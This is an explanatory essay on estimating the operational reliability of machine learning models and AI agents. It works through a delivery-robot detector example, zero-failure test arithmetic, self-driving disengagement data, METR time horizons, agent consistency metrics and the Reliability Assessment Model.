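# Estimating the reliability of machine learning models in operation, and ensuring safety separately

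## What a reliability claim about a learned model says

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that tells pedestrians from lamp posts, engineers collect pictures, label each one with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Companies now use such models to steer cars, read medical scans and operate software for customers. The models make mistakes, and people have to estimate how many because nobody can work it out by reading the internal numbers.

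In engineering, the *reliability* of a system is the probability that it performs its intended function over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. A model therefore has a separate reliability for each combination of use and conditions, and a claim that it is "99% reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. It is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so it depends on things like the brakes and nearby people as well as the model. A reliable model can be part of an unsafe system, so even a good estimate of the model's reliability is not enough to determine whether the system is safe.

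### A detector on a delivery robot

We can illustrate the arithmetic with an invented company whose robots deliver parcels along city pavements. Each robot has a camera and a model, the detector, that finds pedestrians in the images. The robot stops when the detector reports a pedestrian in its way.

Before it can count anything, the company has to decide which outcomes its claim will treat as a *failure* to perform the function. It defines a failure as a pedestrian whom the detector does not report while the robot can still stop. A report that comes half a second too late is therefore a failure, and so is a miss that ends with the pedestrian stepping aside unharmed. A false alarm is not a failure, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would have a perfect record, even though the robot would never deliver a parcel. A real company would want a separate claim about false alarms.

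A *demand* is one occasion on which the model must perform, here one encounter with a pedestrian. The fleet has 20,000 of them a day. Demands are one way to measure *exposure*, the amount of use over which someone counts failures. Miles and hours are others, and for software agents so are tool calls, the requests that an agent sends to other programs. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. The company's profile has three kinds. (The example leaves out rainy days, to keep the sums short.)

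| Situation | Share of encounters | Encounters a day | Miss rate | Expected misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 14,000 | 0.05% | 7 |
| Dry night | 25% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| Rainy night | 5% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| All | 100% | 20,000 | 0.135% | 27 |

The overall miss rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by the profile: 0.70 × 0.05% + 0.25 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.135%. Rainy nights account for one encounter in twenty but more than a third of the misses, so the overall rate depends on the weather as well as on the detector. This example assumes the true rates are known, but a real company has to infer them from test results and incident logs.

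The *operational design domain* is the written set of conditions under which the makers intend the system to run, such as certain districts, a top speed and no snow. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, treat it as the scope of a warranty. The operational profile describes how often different situations occur within this domain. Two cities can both fall within the design domain but have very different shares of rainy nights.

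Drawing the boundary does not produce a list of the situations inside it. A city pavement is an *open environment*, which means that nobody can list all its possible situations in advance and that their frequencies change. "Dry day" covers both a commuter looking at a phone and a child in a dinosaur costume coming out from behind a van.

### Failure definition, envelope, evidence, confidence

Suppose the company advertises its detector as 99.865% reliable. The number is correct (100% minus 0.135%), but the advertisement doesn't define failure, specify the conditions of use or give evidence, so a customer can do almost nothing with it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a well-defined failure definition, a well-specified operating envelope (their term for the conditions of use, including who the users are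 and what inputs they bring) and well-documented evidence.

Without the failure definition, a customer may think that the robots run into 0.135% of the people they meet. Without the envelope, a customer who operates mostly on rainy nights will expect 99.865% and get 99%, which means more than seven times as many misses. Without the evidence, nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure is based on a million checked encounters, a hundred, or none.

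Each part gets harder to write once a model does more than label pictures. For an *AI agent*, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a browser or a database, Pan and colleagues want the failure definition to cover how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. An airline's agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check has failed, even if the caller really was the passenger. They would also count it as a success when an agent notices that its reasoning has no support and hands the case to a human. That seems right, but the definition also needs a limit on how often the agent may do so, because an agent that handed over every case would never be wrong. The robots need a claim about false alarms for the same reason. The envelope for an agent has to include the tools it may call and the kinds of attack its makers expect. Evidence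 from an old configuration may not hold for a new one, so Pan and colleagues call for documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting the affected parts.

A careful claim adds a *confidence level* to these three parts. Any test covers only a sample of encounters, and a lucky sample can make a poor detector look good. So the tester reports a bound with the confidence level of the method that produced it, such as a miss rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the tester used the same method repeatedly, at least 95% of the bounds would be true.

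The uncertainty can be wide, as the work of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, shows. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. In a January note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, so quoting only the 4 hours 49 minutes leaves out most of what METR found.

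A confidence level accounts only for random variation in the choice of test cases. It doesn't account for incorrect labels in the test set or for operating conditions that differ from those during testing, such as a wetter winter.

A full claim for the robots might be: "On pavements inside the design domain, with pedestrians arriving in the stated mix, version 12 of the detector misses fewer than 0.2% of the pedestrians for whom the robot could still stop. Tests on labelled encounters from May support this with 95% confidence." This is clumsier than "99.865% reliable", but it is specific enough that someone could check it and find it false.

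### Labelled data in place of a specification

Engineers have measured the reliability of ordinary software for decades, but applying the same methods to a learned model is difficult, starting with the specification. A bank's program must refuse any payment that would take the balance below the limit. A tester can use that rule to work out the right output for any input and count every departure as a failure. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and conclude that engineers cannot define the function without ambiguity.

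Instead of the rule, engineers have a collection of examples with *labels*, the correct answers against which they check the model's predictions. Kuwajima and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker DENSO, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data (the examples from which the model learns) as the design specification. Under this proposal, if the test data contain no wheelchairs, there are no requirements for how the detector handles them.

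Common practice falls well short of this. Developers usually collect one dataset and split it into training and test sets. The two sets resemble each other, but developers don't know how either relates to the streets where the model will run. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers first specify the expected operating conditions and then collect test data to match. Their sample specification requires 40% of the data to come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. It also requires the model to recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. The delivery company's table has the same form, but it records the detector's actual performance rather than the performance required.

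They also checked how much of an existing quality standard still applies when the software is a learned model. The standard, SQuARE (ISO/IEC 25000), is organized as a tree. For instance, the characteristic "reliability" includes "maturity", which includes the measure "mean time between failures", which is calculated from two elements, operating time and the number of failures. Kuwajima and colleagues judged all 366 such elements against four properties of learned models: no requirements specification, no design specification, little transparency, and little robustness, by which they mean that a slight change in the input can change the output drastically. They found a problem in 20 of the 1,464 combinations.

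At 1.4%, this looks like good news for the standard, and for much of it, it is. Everything under security, compatibility and efficiency came through untouched. The trouble is where the 20 fall. They include the number of functions that are incorrect, which is about as basic a count as software testing has, and four of the 23 elements under reliability:

| What someone has to count | What goes wrong with a learned model |
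|---|---|
| Failures that occurred (for mean time between failures) | Too low: rare cases may not turn up in the time available |
| Failures detected during observation (for the failure rate) | Too low, for the same reason |
| Serious failures avoided, judged by test cases | Imprecise: a slightly different input might have failed |
| Components installed as backups | Unmeasurable: two models may share the same weak points |

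Only the last of these is strictly impossible to measure. An engineer knows roughly how much a second brake adds, but not how much a second detector adds. If both models learned from similar data, they may both miss the child in the costume, and no design document shows whether they will.

This analysis records the judgement of three engineers going through a list, with no measurements on actual systems, and other engineers might mark other cells. People who test ordinary software also miss rare failures, but they can read the code and the specification to see where one might occur, while someone with a learned model has little to read. The entries about failure counts therefore seem the most important of the 20. They mean that the two most familiar reliability figures tend to make a model look more reliable than it is. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest adding the number of trials and the variance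 to the measures. Since nobody can know how many rare cases remain, they also suggest recording how much effort went into searching for them and how many were found per unit of time.

### Per encounter, per mile, or every time

A tester who has settled what a failure is can still report it in several ways, and they are not interchangeable.

The *probability of failure on demand*, *p*, is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. It suits the detector, which is needed only when a pedestrian appears. If failures are independent of one another, the probability of completing *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the detector, this is 99.865% over a single encounter and 0.99865⁵⁰⁰, or about 51%, over 500 encounters in the usual mix. Both numbers are the reliability of the same detector, which is why the definition includes a stated amount of use.

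A *failure rate* is failures divided by miles or hours. It suits systems that are at work all the time, where nobody can say how many separate demands there were. Pan and colleagues work through a public example, the reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California file whenever a car drops out of autonomous mode (a "disengagement"). Between December 2017 and November 2019 four companies reported 479 of these:

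| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo has the highest raw count because it drove around 2.7 million miles, compared with around 100,000 for Zoox. Its rate per mile is the lowest, and Zoox's is about seven times as high.

If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *t* miles without one is e^(−*λt*). A Waymo car of that period therefore had about a 92% chance of covering 1,000 miles without a disengagement, and a Zoox car about 55%. These figures are rough because disengagements came in clusters. Monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would produce at Waymo and about three times as much at Pony AI. Clustering also makes it harder to tell whether a rate has improved. Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, which is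 weak evidence of improvement if clustering is ignored, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change once they allowed for clustering. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction.

The definition of failure matters here too. A disengagement often means that a human driver took over, not that the car crashed, so the count leaves out dangerous behavior that the driver fails to react to.

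Converting a rate per demand into a rate per mile requires knowing how many demands occur per mile. If the delivery robots moved to streets with half as many pedestrians per mile, and the same mix of weather and light, misses per mile would halve without any change in the detector. A company that reports only the per-mile figure can therefore improve it by moving its robots to quieter streets.

*All-of-k success* is the chance that a system succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. Pan and colleagues list it among the measures for agents, because a business that gives an agent a routine job wants the job done every time. This chance falls quickly as *k* grows. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

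Independence is a strong assumption, though, and there is evidence against it for agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, includes a breakdown of results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. But it succeeded in every run on around a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about 1.6% of the tasks.

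Two agents can both average 90% over single attempts and still differ greatly in use. One always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its all-of-eight score is also 90%, and its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task, so its all-of-eight score is 43% and its owner can't avoid the failures by withholding particular tasks.

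### What success rate to demand

Time horizons also show how far a result can move when nothing changes except the success rate that somebody asks for. METR gives each agent a suite of around 230 tasks, mostly in software, each with a length in human working time. It then fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR can use the fitted curve to find the longest task for any success rate *p*, which has length *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). The horizon is *h* at 50% and *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*) at 80%.

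In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The figures in the same analysis imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Both horizons come from the same agent, tasks and runs, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% is enough to cut the horizon to about a tenth.

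Both figures are sensitive to the task results included and to the choice of curve. The agent occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattens the whole fitted curve. When METR's analyst replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the agent's record. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Across reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. These shifts are large, but much smaller than the tenfold difference between requiring 50% success and requiring 80%.

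METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of well under a minute, but that number is not credible. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the present suite has in total. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, every model would level off at 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

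This matters because many uses need high success rates. According to the same note, a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand over tasks of that length, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Even 98% would be far too low for the robots, because the detector would miss 400 pedestrians a day at that rate and 4,000 a day at 80%.

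### Measuring agents without a full definition

Every term in the classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. It is unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Agents have no fixed operational profile, because they may meet any web page, tool or instruction. Their operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software and users change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore measure twelve behaviours that they think any reliable agent should show, rather than trying to estimate the probability of failure-free operation. They group these behaviours under four headings borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

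*Consistency* is whether repeated runs of the same task have similar results, steps and costs. *Robustness* is how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools break, data formats change or the user rephrases the request. *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. *Safety*, in this narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks set rules, such as a requirement to verify a caller's identity, and how bad the consequences are.

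To measure consistency of outcome, the experimenters run the agent several times on each task, take the share of successes *p̂*, and compute (2*p̂* − 1)². If the correct action is to approve a refund, an agent that approves it in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task. An agent that approves it every time scores 1, and so does one that wrongly refuses it every time. The measure is deliberately separate from success, so a high consistency score is not a reliability claim in the classical sense.

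Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant with a browser and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the sampling temperature set to zero wherever a model allowed it. They also gave the agents five paraphrases of every instruction and, in separate runs, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

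Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by the combined score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did noticeably worse when the user reworded the request. In recent models, stated confidence matched the average success rate more closely. The ability to tell beforehand which tasks would go wrong improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and an operator needs that ability to decide which results to double-check.

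Rabanser and colleagues grant that a perfectly accurate agent would make all this unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, but they say no current model is near that on realistic tasks. Their experiment has more serious limits. It covered two sets of tasks, a small part of what agents do, and used only one program per set to let the model act. Another language model judged the rule violations. The combined score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so someone with other priorities could weight them differently and get another ranking.

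They keep safety out of that average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still have a good mean score. Instead, they enforce a separate constraint on any decline in the safety measures.

None of the twelve measures gives a failure rate in operation. Calculating one requires records of both failures in the field and how much the system was used, which California required the car companies to keep. Pan and colleagues looked for such records for agents and found collections of incident reports. These are useful for learning what goes wrong, but they don't include how many tasks or tool calls succeeded over the same period, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

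## Testing before deployment and how much it can prove

A company that has not yet released its product has no record of failures in use, so it has to create one by testing. The delivery company sends out a few robots with human minders and records their encounters with pedestrians. People label every encounter, and the company counts how many pedestrians the detector missed. It then has to work out from this count how high the true miss rate could be.

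### When the test produces no failures

If the detector's true miss rate is *p* and encounters are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss. At a miss rate of 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters, so doing so is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, because a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or higher would get that far less than 5% of the time.

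Observing *n* encounters without a failure supports the claim that the failure probability per encounter is below *p*, with 95% confidence, when (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

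At 20,000 encounters a day, the full fleet would take 150 days to reach three million, and somebody would have to label them all. A few test robots would take decades to reach the same number.

A zero-failure test is short, but it rejects many good detectors. The company's detector has a true miss rate of 0.135%, which meets the previous section's claim of "below 0.2%", but it has only a 13% chance of completing 1,497 encounters without a miss. After a single miss, the company would have to abandon the claim or test for longer.

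Suppose the company tests for longer and finds 27 misses in 20,000 encounters. The observed rate is 0.135%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09% to 0.20%. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of 27 or more misses. If it were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of 27 or fewer. Even with 27 misses, the upper end of the interval is about twice the lower end. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many encounters.

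The longer test is much less likely to fail a good detector. If the company tests 20,000 encounters and allows up to 29 misses, a detector that misses 0.2% of encounters still has less than a 5% chance of passing, but one that misses 0.135% passes about 70% of the time. The company must fix the length and the pass mark before it starts. A detector that misses 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing the 1,497-encounter test on a single attempt, but if the company repeats the test after each failure, that detector has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

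### Counting deaths instead of misses

The harms that people fear most are rarer than missed pedestrians. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, with miles in place of encounters. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

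This is the most favourable case, because real cars would have some fatal crashes during so long a test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to estimate the rate, or to show that the cars were better than human drivers:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
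| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement if it exists. If the cars were just 5% better, meeting that requirement for deaths would take 215 billion miles. Without the requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough to test for a 20% lower death rate, but a fleet that was 20% better would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Safer cars are also involved in fewer deaths, which makes their death rate harder to estimate.

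Accepting a lower confidence level doesn't help much. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million, but the 100 cars would still need nearly three years to drive that far. The calculation also understates the difficulty by treating the human death rate as known and fixed, when it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

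The result for crashes is much less discouraging, since a company could show in about a month of perfect driving that its cars crash no more often than people do. The impossible figures apply to rare events when the driving record is the only evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software dependability, agrees with the RAND conclusion on the condition that accident-free driving is the only evidence (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post).

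### The same limit for all software

Strigini had worked on the general problem long before self-driving cars. In the early 1990s, several researchers asked whether anyone could demonstrate the failure rates wanted from software in aircraft and other critical systems. Aviation regulators want failures that could bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

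In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli examined two possible ways to avoid excessive testing. One is to fit a *reliability growth model*, a curve of how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and extrapolate it. They found that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing. Each repair also creates a slightly different program, whose record starts on the day of the repair.

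Redundancy is the other way to try to avoid such lengthy testing. If separate teams write two programs, each with a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a demand, and the programs fail independently, both will fail together once in ten billion demands on average. But this figure depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli argue no experiment could justify at such low failure rates. Confirming that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as confirming the same failure rate for a single program. Two detectors trained on similar pictures have the same problem.

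*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined a wider range of evidence: growth models, tests of a finished program, calculations from a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. It found limits to what each could validate. Combining them raises the level of reliability that people can justify, but the paper concluded that no method existed for validating extremely low failure rates in complex software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

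These arguments do not rule out testing modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because of this limit, he thinks safety standards are unlikely to require such numbers, and engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. His position is compatible with the arguments above, since the delivery company can test a claim of 0.2% in a few weeks even though it cannot test a claim of one in a billion at all.

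The arithmetic doesn't depend on how the software was made, so it applies equally to learned models, whose developers can't fall back on reading the code.

### Starting from what the engineers already know

An engineer who has tested nine earlier versions of a detector knows something about the tenth before testing it. *Bayesian inference* combines such knowledge with test results. Before the test, the engineer assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and these probabilities together form the *prior*. The test results then shift probability towards the miss rates that fit them better.

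The choice of prior matters a great deal when there are few failures. Suppose the engineer initially treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* encounters without a miss, the probability of another *n* without one is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. So even after a million encounters without a miss, the engineer would put the chance of no misses in the next million at only about 50%.

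A better-informed prior gives a stronger result, but few engineers could honestly assign a probability to every miss rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as an 80% probability that the miss rate is at most 0.01%. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the target is a miss rate of at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.01%, the highest rate that the belief allows, and the remaining 20% just above 0.1%. There the detector would be unacceptable, but only just, so it would have the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* clean encounters, the odds that the detector meets the target are:

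(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after 1,731 encounters, whereas the test without a prior needed 2,995. If the engineer starts with a probability of 90% instead of 80%, 830 encounters are enough. Starting with 50% takes 3,270, which is more than the test without a prior needed.

The shorter test relies on the belief being right but can hardly check it. A detector that misses 0.05% of pedestrians, five times the believed limit, would still get through 1,731 encounters without a miss about 42% of the time. Further encounters without a miss would not raise the engineer's 80% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01%, because in the worst case the remaining 20% of the probability lies on rates just above that limit.

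So the belief needs its own good evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider such evidence hard to gather for learned models, which are sensitive to small input changes and accept an enormous number of inputs. Records from version 9 are also less informative about version 10 if the company retrained the detector in between.

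### Allowing some failures and planning for both mistakes

*Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a prior to choose how long a test runs and how many failures it allows, weighing two risks. The paper defines the *consumer's risk* as the probability that a fleet that has passed is worse than customers can accept, and the *producer's risk* as the probability that a fleet that has failed was good enough.

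Their worked example counts disengagements and takes its prior from Waymo's California records for the same two years as the table in the previous section. Each car drives 210 miles a day. Customers reject a rate of 0.016 disengagements per car per day or more, and the producer considers 0.013 or less good enough. All of the plans below keep the consumer's risk at or below 8.6%:

| Days of testing, summed over all cars | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
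|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 10 | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| 965 | 15 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| 1,302 | 21 | 9.9% | 76.3% |
| 2,833 | 50 | Just under 2% | Over 90% |

If the test allows no disengagements, the producer's risk is about 31% and the chance of passing is about 25%. The delivery company's 1,497-encounter test had the same weakness. A producer who can test for more days can allow more failures and is less likely to have a good fleet rejected.

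The consumer's risk, the probability that a passing fleet is unacceptable, is only 8.6%, mostly because of the prior. A fleet with exactly 0.016 disengagements a day, the rate that customers reject, would average about 21 in 1,302 days and pass about 57% of the time, but Waymo's earlier record had already made such a high rate unlikely. A newcomer with no record could not use this plan and would need a much stricter test.

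### Testing more of what goes wrong

Testers can also save time by concentrating on difficult situations. This approach, called *accelerated testing*, has long been used for physical products. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues list more frequent use, harder inputs and a harsher environment as ways to accelerate a test. The delivery company could replay recorded encounters faster than real time, add glare to the images, or send its test robots out mainly in the rain. With an AI agent, testers might reword requests or plant traps in the material the agent reads.

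Testing a model under artificially harsh conditions can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't give a failure rate for normal use. An engineer can run a light bulb at too high a voltage and estimate how long it would last at the normal one, because the relationship between voltage and lifetime has been measured. There is no comparable rule for converting a miss rate on images with artificial glare into a miss rate on ordinary images.

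*Scenario-based testing* makes the conversion easier because the tester stages a specific situation whose frequency is known separately. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one encounter out of 10,000. The company stages this 299 times, with a dummy on a track, and the detector reports the dummy every time. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such children. Such misses would occur in fewer than one in a million encounters overall. Waiting for 299 real cases would have taken about three million encounters.

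Staged tests greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but they require a good estimate of how often children run into the road and a dummy that is as hard to detect as a child. They also cover only the scenario being staged, and the company can't stage one it hasn't thought of, such as a child in a dinosaur costume.

The reduction in testing is much smaller when the company needs the overall miss rate. It could test a larger share of rainy nights than the operational profile contains, then weight each situation's miss rate by its share of the profile. Using the miss rates from the previous section, the best test mix is about 49% dry days, 35% dry nights and 16% rainy nights. This mix needs about a quarter fewer encounters than the operational profile to reach the same precision. Rainy nights have the highest miss rate, but dry days and dry nights together account for more than half of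 the misses, so the company still has to measure them.

Testers can also stage scenarios in simulation, which costs less and avoids injuries. Dong and colleagues accept this only if the testers can justify the simulation's realism, cover enough scenarios and check the simulation with at least some real-world testing. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests as alternatives to centuries of test driving, but warn that even these may not establish a car's safety before its release.

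### The Reliability Assessment Model

The delivery company's overall miss rate is found by multiplying each of three situations' share of encounters by its miss rate, then adding the results. The *Reliability Assessment Model* of Dong and colleagues uses the same sum over a much finer division of the inputs. It estimates the probability that a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, will assign the wrong category to the next input in actual use.

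A puzzle set by the rail company Siemens Mobility illustrates this. Each input is a point in a square, and the classifier has to assign the point to one of two categories, as it might with red and green traffic lights.

1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** From the distances between points with different labels, they estimate how small a cell has to be to contain only one right answer. The limit comes to 0.004013 of the square's side. They choose 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
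2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** Most cells contain no data at all, so counting would not work. Instead they spread the weight of each data point over the area around it, add up the results, and read off the value at the centre of each cell.
3. **Estimate the misclassification rate inside each cell.** They generate random points in the cell and find the share that the classifier gets wrong. If the cell contains labelled data, the label gives the right answer. If it is empty, they take the classifier's own most common answer as right. If it contains data with different labels, they count every answer in it as wrong.
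4. **Multiply and add.** With *Op*ᵢ for the probability of cell *i* in use and *λ*ᵢ for its misclassification rate, the overall probability of misclassification is *λ* = Σ *Op*ᵢ*λ*ᵢ. They also combine the statistical uncertainty of all the estimates into an upper bound on *λ*.

They applied this to the Siemens puzzle and to two similar datasets of their own:

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Estimated *λ* | 97.5% upper bound on *λ* |
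|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens puzzle | 1.80% | 0.4891% | 0.4899% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.8290% | 0.8319% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.5249% | 0.5252% |

The estimates are far below the error rates on test data, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the method also assumes that the data represent actual use. If they do, the error rate on test data is an estimate of the same probability, and the two estimates should roughly agree.

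The treatment of empty cells may explain much of the gap. If a classifier is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, its most common answer is wrong too, and step 3 records the cell as almost free of errors. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation. The upper bounds don't reveal the problem, because they all lie within half a percent of the estimates and reflect only the statistical uncertainty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a classifier does very badly across a whole region, and suggest paying people to label more inputs there.

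Images are a bigger problem because they have so many pixels. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784, and splitting the brightness of each into only two ranges would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each picture into eight numbers, or 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and estimate frequencies among the compressed versions. They then examine a random selection of cells, each surrounding an existing picture. This takes 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so 10,000 CIFAR-10 cells take almost 19 hours.

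This makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out inputs unlike any picture in the collection. It also means the upper bound accounts only for the random choice of cells, not for errors in the frequencies or in the rates within cells. For MNIST the bound was also rather loose, because a small number of cells had much of the total weight.

On CIFAR-10, the reliability estimate also depended heavily on robustness. Dong and colleagues retrained the classifier on deliberately altered pictures, which made it more robust but raised its error rate on test data from 8.54% to 16.28%. Their method still rated the retrained classifier as more reliable, though somebody who expects ordinary photographs would probably prefer the original. In a later experiment with a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of retraining cut a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98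 to about 0.81. They concluded from that experiment that retraining could harm reliability if it reduced accuracy too much.

### What all of these methods assume

The zero-failure formula requires independent encounters. If the robots meet the same commuters at the same crossing every morning, those encounters provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In the extreme case, 2,995 encounters might consist of 299 distinct ones, each repeated about ten times. They would then support only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, not below 0.1%. The Reliability Assessment Model also requires the estimates for different cells to be independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

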